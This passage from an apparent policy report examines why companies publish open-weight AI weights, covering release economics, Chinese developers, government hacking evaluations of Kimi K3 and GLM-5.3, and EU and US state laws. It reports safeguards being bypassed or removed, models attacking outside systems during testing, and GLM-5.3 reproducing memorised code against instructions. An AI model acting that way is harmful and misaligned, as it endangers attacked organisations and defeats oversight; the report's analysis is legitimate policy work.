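where *C* is the extra profit from its other sales, *A* is the value of wider adoption, including reputation and recruitment, *R* is the profit it would have made by selling exclusive access, and *L* is its expected liability: the chance of having to pay for harm, multiplied by the amount.

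The figures below are invented, for a cloud company that is deciding what to do with a model. All are in millions of dollars.

| | First model | Same model, higher liability | Bigger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from other sales (*C*) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Value of adoption (*A*) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Profit from exclusive access (*R*) | 200 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Expected liability (*L*) | 50 | 500 | 100 |
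| Training cost | 300 | 300 | 2,000 |
| **Result if open** | **250** | **−200** | **−900** |
| **Result if closed** | **−100** | **−100** | **1,000** |

With the first model, the company gains 600 by publishing and gives up 250, so it publishes. The liability of 50 could represent a 1% chance of paying $5 billion. If that chance rises above 8%, *L* exceeds 400 and the company does better by keeping the weights private. The second column shows a chance of 10%.

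The condition leaves out training cost because the company has spent that money whether or not it publishes. The company would release the first model even if training had cost $3 billion, though it wouldn't have started training if it had expected that cost. An open version brings in 550 after liability, so a company planning to give the model away would spend no more than that on training.

The bigger model shows how rising costs could lead companies to stop releasing weights. The company's other sales have doubled but still fall far short of the $2 billion cost, while selling exclusive access would cover it. So the company builds the model and keeps it closed. If exclusive access were worth only $1.5 billion, neither releasing the weights nor selling access would cover the cost, and the company wouldn't build the model.

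*R* also depends on what competitors offer. Nobody will pay much for exclusive access to a model that is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, so a company that trails the best open models gives up little by publishing its weights. If it took the lead, its weights would be worth selling. The motive that leads these four companies to publish near-frontier models could therefore stop them from publishing a frontier one.

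### Whether they could pay for a frontier model

Training Large 4 cost Mistral roughly $23 million in computing, assuming a price of $4 per chip-hour. Mistral has disclosed that it trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, or about 5.8 million chip-hours (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Assuming each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5.

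At the same price, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount *AI 2027* gave Agent-0, would cost about $1.1 billion. That covers only the final run. With staff, data, failed experiments and smaller test runs included, the total cost of a frontier model may be several times higher.

Nvidia could easily afford that, since $1.1 billion is less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. Amazon could too. Reflection has computing agreements worth billions of dollars, according to Forlini, so it might be able to afford a run of this size, but the risk would be much greater. Mistral would probably need far more outside money, and Brookings notes that investors have put much less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

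However, the richer companies, Nvidia and Amazon, have shown little sign of wanting to lead. Nvidia reportedly wants a model that can compete with the Chinese open ones, and it promises that Nemotron 4 will be the most efficient in its class. Amazon advertises Ergo's speed and low cost. Mistral has much less money than either, but it has committed to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly".

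Nvidia also has a reason not to undercut the closed companies too much, because they buy its chips. By August 2026, Nvidia had committed up to $105 billion in credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. A free model as good as OpenAI's best would increase overall demand for chips but could leave one of Nvidia's largest partners unable to pay its bills. Nvidia does best if open models are good enough to spread AI widely and closed ones are still worth paying for.

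### Whether the motive survives more capable models

As models become more capable, companies should gain more from selling complements such as computing. Nvidia points out in its *2026 Annual Report* that models that reason before answering generate far more tokens, and every token requires computing. Demand for models that customers can run independently may also grow, since governments are more likely to restrict closed models that are dangerous. As long as these companies trail the frontier, releasing weights will also lose them little revenue from selling access to their models.

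The remaining restraint is liability, which is a poor substitute for a safety rule because the company considers only what it expects to pay. Suppose a release causes $5 billion of expected harm, but victims can recover only 1% of it from the developer. *L* is then $50 million, as for the first model in the example, and the company releases the weights. All four companies signed the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace. This makes misuse harder to stop and makes it harder for victims to prove whose model caused the damage. So the complement motive could easily lead a company to release a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, unless the law or its own policy stops it.

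In 2025, Amazon and Nvidia both published policies on the risks of frontier models. Amazon set thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and promised not to deploy a model above them without suitable safeguards. As with Meta's framework, this condition should be much harder to meet for open weights than for a hosted service.

Mistral planned about three weeks of testing before it released Large 4's weights, with government authorities among the testers. Mistral reports that the finished model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure means little once someone retrains the model. A better argument for the release is that Large 4 added little to what attackers could already download. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and fix software flaws, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 56% and 57%.

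## Why Chinese developers publish their strongest models

Most Western companies that publish weights trail the best open models, so they couldn't charge much for exclusive access. This reason doesn't apply to Moonshot, which had the best open-weight model in the world in November 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two other Chinese AI companies, also publish their leading models. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, is a less clear case.

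### The releases of 2026

The table lists the four companies' main models of 2026. Where the exact day is uncertain, it gives the latest possible date.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April | By July | Not confirmed |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | By 16 June | 16 June | Open |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 23–30 July | Custom |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | About 28 August | Not confirmed |
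| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | By August | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | By 17 October | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 17 October–4 November | 4 November | Not confirmed |

Alibaba is the most likely of the four to have kept its best model closed. In 2025 it published the weights of many smaller Qwen models but not those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. It is unclear whether it has published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

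The licences vary even within one company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released a 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Vultr, a hosting company, gives the same size for GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper relative of the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed.

### Whether the weights are coming out later

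A developer could retreat from open release gradually, by waiting longer each time between selling a model and publishing its weights. Recent releases show some signs of a wait. CAISI describes Kimi K2 Thinking as open-weight from its release on 6 November 2025, and GLM-5.2 as open-weight from its release in June 2026. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) described them as available by 30 July. Z.ai took two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3.

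The wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro was at most 18 days, and there may have been none. The upper limit is 18 days because Lambert was still asking on 17 October what had happened to Moonshot since K3.

The delay has grown from nothing to a week or two, but a few releases by two companies are not enough to show a trend. The companies may also have had different reasons. Z.ai said it was testing and strengthening its safeguards, whereas Moonshot may have been preparing its software or benefiting from a short period as the only seller. A two-week delay adds little to a four-month lag, but a six-month delay would more than double that lag and would amount to a retreat even if the developer eventually published everything.

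### Reputation, customers and staff

The usual explanation starts with DeepSeek, whose open model of January 2025 showed that China was much closer to the frontier than most people had thought. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that other Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received that an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Alibaba has another reason, because people who build on Qwen may also buy Chinese cloud services. Amazon has the same motive for publishing Ergo.

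Many foreign customers don't want to send their data to a company in China, a problem American developers have less often. Open weights also let these customers run a model on their own machines or rent it from a host they trust. If Kimi and GLM were closed, their developers would have to earn these customers' trust while competing against better closed American models.

Price helps too. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it competed with, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai was also lucky with its timing. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The suspension showed anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 that they could suddenly lose access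 to a closed model.

Refusals by closed models can also lead people to use open ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, where most people download open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

The number of people who use these models is hard to estimate. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, but one company's servers may download the same model many times, and people who rent the model from a host don't download it.

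The companies make these decisions, and the government tolerates them. Webster is sure that the government could stop them from publishing weights, and infers that it didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government's position could change. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on some AI technology for hacking.

### Too few chips to serve everyone

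Chinese developers have limited access to advanced chips, and chips that are serving today's users can't train the next model at the same time. Webster lists this constraint among the reasons for open release. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting other companies serve them.

Suppose customers want 300 units of computing a month at a price of 1 each, but the developer can spare only 100.

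- **Closed:** the developer sells its 100 units and earns 100. The other customers go elsewhere.
- **Open, with a 20% share of hosts' revenue:** the developer still sells 100 units. Hosts sell the other 200 and pay it 40, for a total of 140.
- **Open, with no payments from hosts:** the developer earns 100, the same as if it had kept the model closed, and gains the publicity.

Hosts also compete on price. In the second case, the developer gains only if the price falls by less than about 29%, since 140 × 0.71 is roughly 100. It could also have kept the model closed and raised its price, though that is difficult for a company whose main attraction is low prices.

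If the developer had enough chips to serve everyone, it would earn 300 by keeping the model closed. If it published the weights and hosts took half the customers, it would earn 150 from its own customers and 30 from the hosts, for a total of 180. American chip controls may therefore be one reason Chinese developers publish their weights, and they would have less reason to do so if they had plenty of chips.

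### The need for revenue

The developers still have to pay for the next model. Lambert reports that several prominent open developers now require companies above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement, so that the developers can claim a share of what hosts earn from reselling access. He links to a discussion of Moonshot as an example.

These terms are easiest to enforce against large hosting companies, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect, and are nearly useless against a business that runs the model privately. Moonshot has also tried requiring products to display the Kimi name, as Meta does with Muse, but Lambert says almost no one complies.

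Revenue sharing lets developers charge hosts without ending open release. It may also prolong open release, because a developer that earns money from every host has less reason to withhold its weights. But if the share were too high, hosts would switch to the next-best open model. Moonshot could charge for K3.1 Pro in November because the model was well ahead of other open models, and a developer with the second-best model would find it harder to charge.

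Stock-market listings add to the pressure to keep models closed, because public shareholders will presumably ask why a company gives away its main product. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and still published GLM-5.3 afterwards, so a listing isn't enough to stop open release, at least not quickly.

Z.ai has also found a way to spend less on each release. According to Z.ai's download page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the stages that follow the expensive initial training. A developer that can produce a much better model in two months without training a new base has less to earn back from each release.

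### Overseas chips and American models

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. He said the company had acquired servers with GB300 processors and had used such processors in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Nvidia's chief executive didn't think a ban on Chinese AI was the right response.

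The government has since tightened the rules on overseas computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

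That would lengthen the frontier lag even if Moonshot published every model it made. Suppose Moonshot is the only strong open developer and releases a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release. The lag then climbs from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. With a year between releases, it climbs to fifteen months and averages nine. Other developers' releases would keep the lag from climbing as far, but the rule applies to other Chinese companies too.

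So a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers more reason to publish their models but also leaves them with fewer good models to publish. Which effect is stronger depends partly on Chinese chips. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 processors already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). That helps with serving users, but it is little evidence that the same chips could train a successor.

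Distillation also saves computing, because a stronger model's answers are good training data that takes little computing to produce. People disagree about how much it has helped the Chinese developers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai didn't answer Axios's request for comment. But dualuse ran a private test of an earlier model, GLM 5.1, which people had accused Z.ai of distilling from Claude Opus 4.6. The test used real flaws that the testers had discovered themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 was better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting these flaws, which shouldn't happen if it were purely a copy.

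The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Claude Fable 5 became public only in June, Anthropic suspended it within days, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Fable's answers could have helped with the last stages of training, but hardly with most of it.

Distillation affects the decision to release a model mainly by making the model cheaper to develop, so the developer needs less revenue to justify it. If American companies blocked distillation, their Chinese competitors would have to spend more on each model and have a stronger reason to sell exclusive access.

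### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence against the prediction that developers would stop releasing weights before their models became dangerous. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and trailed the frontier by about three months, and its developer could have sold it as a closed product. Two governments tested its hacking ability just before the company released the weights.

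The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They used two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The scale runs from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage on any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

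The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest public models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

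This appears to be the network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to beat, in April. If so, an open-weight model beat the same network about three months later, well before the October date implied by a six-month lag. The earlier suggestion that no such result existed by then would also be wrong. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it access to them.

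One success in ten tries is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that an attack could succeed. In a real company, nine failed attacks might well alert somebody before the tenth succeeded.

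For the comparison with American models, the evaluators switched off those models' external safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. They left K3's safeguards unchanged, and these didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So although the American models were far more capable, the difference in what a criminal could get from each model was probably smaller, and K3 may have been more useful to one. The evaluators also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

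Moonshot published K3's weights anyway. By the standards of July 2026, the release was defensible as far as hacking was concerned, because public closed models were much better at hacking and K3 couldn't finish an exploit. But the assessment covered only hacking, not biology, which was Meta's main worry with Muse Spark.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at building exploits than at other tasks. This is plausible because American companies block most requests to build exploits, so training on their models' answers would provide plenty of good code but very few attacks. If that is right, K3's weakness came from a gap in its training data, which another developer could fill.

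### GLM-5.3 a month later

Z.ai filled the gap within weeks. The company trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments and published these results. Each ExploitGym figure is the number of tasks solved out of 869 within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
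| ExploitBench, exploiting them (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, exploiting them | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

A developer's own numbers deserve some suspicion, but Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match those the two governments measured. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

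The CyberGym scores are less informative than they seem. All of these models find known flaws about equally well, and memory may be part of the reason. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with deliberately planted flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on remembered code, which makes every score on open-source code less reliable.

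GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview differ in how often they build exploits, but their difference on ExploitBench is too small to mean much. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

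Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attacks modelled on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, the same lag it had found for GLM-5.2 in July. The open models were therefore keeping pace with a fast-moving frontier.

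GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit on ten 80-gigabyte processors, while K3's need 35. Size is therefore a poor guide to which open model is more dangerous.

OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss can be used to judge these releases by how much risk they add. K3 raised the best open-weight score on ExploitBench from 24% in June to 32% in July, which might count as a small addition to the risk. GLM-5.3 raised it to 54% in August. It is hard to see how that increase could count as small, especially since GLM-5.3 scored about as high as a model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

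There is less evidence of actual harm than the test results suggest. By 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for this view, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In August, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

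### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai is the only one of the four that clearly delayed weights for safety reasons. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners controlled access. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly warning about open-weight models that hack at or near the level of the best closed ones.

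Z.ai was fairly open about the danger. It published the model's hacking scores and wrote that its hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model on hacking, so presumably only the speed was unexpected. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public. But the model's download page has no results for biological or chemical weapons, no test of the safeguards, and no threshold above which Z.ai wouldn't publish. There, Z.ai presents hacking mostly as another of the model's strengths. It is less clear how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba test for such abilities before a release.

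Z.ai argued that it should go ahead because defenders need the model too. It launched a disclosure site listing more than 2,400 flaws that GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, which helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws while the public had no access. Anthropic's partners had months to fix what they found, but Z.ai's had two weeks, which is too short for many organisations to install a fix even after it is written.

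The delay also didn't produce safeguards that worked. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and Irregular met no refusals when it used the published weights. A delay is useful because it gives defenders time, but Z.ai set the length of this one on the day it announced the model, before its partners could have told it how long they needed.

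## European and American state laws that set duties by training compute

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have tried to regulate such decisions. They all use training compute to identify the models that need the most care. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the two states' laws, a figure that also appears in China's draft export controls. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

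### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so each training token requires 6 × 42 × 10⁹, or 2.52 × 10¹¹, FLOP. Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the number of training tokens needed to reach it. The table shows the same calculation for two other open-weight models.

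| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 3,270 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold. Muse Spark Open is far more capable, but by this formula it crosses the threshold only if Meta used more than 40 trillion tokens. That is plausible, since Meta used about that many for Llama 4 Scout, but 400 trillion is not plausible.

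The formula covers ordinary training on a fixed set of data and leaves out much of what developers now do afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the useful ones. Generating the attempts takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, and training on the useful ones takes another 6*N* per token. Suppose a developer trains a 42-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on half of them, which adds 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold, although the first stage was well under it.

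The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the compute total, and California's SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. But neither total includes the compute used to train a stronger model from which a developer distils. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 is below both laws' thresholds, even though it nearly matched GPT-5.

### What the EU waives for open models

The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, and a free download counts as an offer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say which duties an open-source developer escapes:

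- keeping technical documentation for regulators
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The reasoning is that published weights and usage information make a model fairly transparent but reveal little about the data used to train it.

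Many open-weight models don't qualify for the waiver, because the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, and treat charging for use above a certain scale as monetisation. Muse Spark Open's special terms for large companies therefore probably disqualify it, whatever its training compute. The revenue-sharing licences of some Chinese developers have the same problem. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, should qualify. A developer can sell optional services around a free model, so Amazon's paid hosting wouldn't by itself disqualify Ergo.

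### Why the waiver ends at systemic risk

The waiver does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The waived duties concern transparency, which publishing a model partly provides. This argument for the waiver does not extend to systemic risk, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to closed models, so losing the waiver mostly means that open developers face the same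 rules as their closed competitors.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this class if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

The first argument could help open developers, since their models usually trail the frontier by months. Under the guidelines, the required level of capability will change as the best models improve, whereas OpenAI's danger threshold for gpt-oss is fixed. A model that can build working exploits doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out, but its developer gains a stronger case for removing it from the systemic-risk class. The Commission could still consider the model's benchmark scores and how far its training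 compute exceeds the threshold.

The guidelines handle later training more sensibly, treating everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, so the duty to assess risk continues. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, including a large jump in hacking ability, came from such training. If the base model poses systemic risk, Z.ai can't treat GLM-5.3 as a minor update that needs no further risk assessment.

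Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes responsible as a provider only if they use more than a third of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so whoever does it would normally have no duties under this part of the Act.

### What a developer can do before it loses control

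A company can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues write that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning the people who build on the model.

The code's safety chapter also contains two stricter commitments. A company's safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and suit the way it plans to release the model. The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not put a model on the market if its risk exceeds that level.

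Together, these commitments could rule out publishing a dangerous model. A developer whose tests show that a model could seriously help an attacker would struggle to explain which safeguards would still work after the model is downloaded. But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and could set it too high.

The code's rules on theft are less strict. A company has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes or deletes them, and doesn't have to protect them at all if a more capable model is already available to download. The second exemption is a marginal-risk test, and like OpenAI's, it gets easier to pass with every strong open release.

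Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign have to find another way to show the European Commission that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more questions from it.

### Enforcement in the EU by December 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses, such as those in regulated products. The amendment did not change the start date for general-purpose models.

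The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A €15 million fine would be well over half of what Mistral spent on computing to train Large 4. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for enforcement cases on 20 July.

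The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission hasn't published the full list of recipients. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) puts the number at more than 30 companies and connects the requests to incidents in which models attacked outside systems during testing. One of those models was Meta's Muse Spark, but Meta hadn't published any Muse Spark weights at the time.

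In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both cases concern closed models. No case over an open-weight release appears to have become public by early December.

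The Act more clearly covers an open-weight release than a model that escapes from a laboratory, because a model that anyone in Europe can download is plainly on the market. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it is unclear how far it covers an escaped model. However, a recall of an open-weight model wouldn't reach the copies people had already downloaded.

The Commission also has limited capacity, with only about 40 people in the AI safety unit of its AI Office, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). They may soon have many more models to supervise. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The law lets the Commission change this threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*), but in April it hadn't committed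 to doing so. Raising it to 10²⁶ would free most open-weight developers from the presumption and restore the waiver for those with a suitable licence.

### SB 1047 and the argument over shutdown

California came closer than the EU to an explicit ban on dangerous releases. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million. At the price and chip speed assumed for Mistral Large 4, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $111 million, so the two thresholds were nearly equivalent. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, used less than half the threshold compute.

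The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan and be able to shut a covered model down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

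Critics read early drafts as requiring a developer to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models still had to take reasonable care that modified versions wouldn't cause critical harm. Responsibility passed to someone else only if they fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. The attacker OpenAI later imagined for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget, which is below that threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the attacker's version.

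Opponents, including Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that nobody would publish a large model under such terms, and that this would hurt researchers and start-ups that depend on open models. Supporters replied that the bill didn't cover smaller models, and that a company unable to take reasonable care against mass deaths shouldn't publish the weights. Both sides were probably right about the bill's effect, but they disagreed about whether it was desirable.

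Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was to the bill's scope, not its treatment of open weights. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. GLM-5.3, which is smaller than Kimi K3 but more dangerous, supports his argument. That is a reason to regulate more models, but California's next law kept the same compute threshold and imposed weaker duties.

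### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after the legislature had passed a stricter version in June. That version would have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition, cut the fines and made the law similar to California's.

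| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test, add safeguards, be able to shut down | Publish a safety framework and reports, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
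| Prohibits dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

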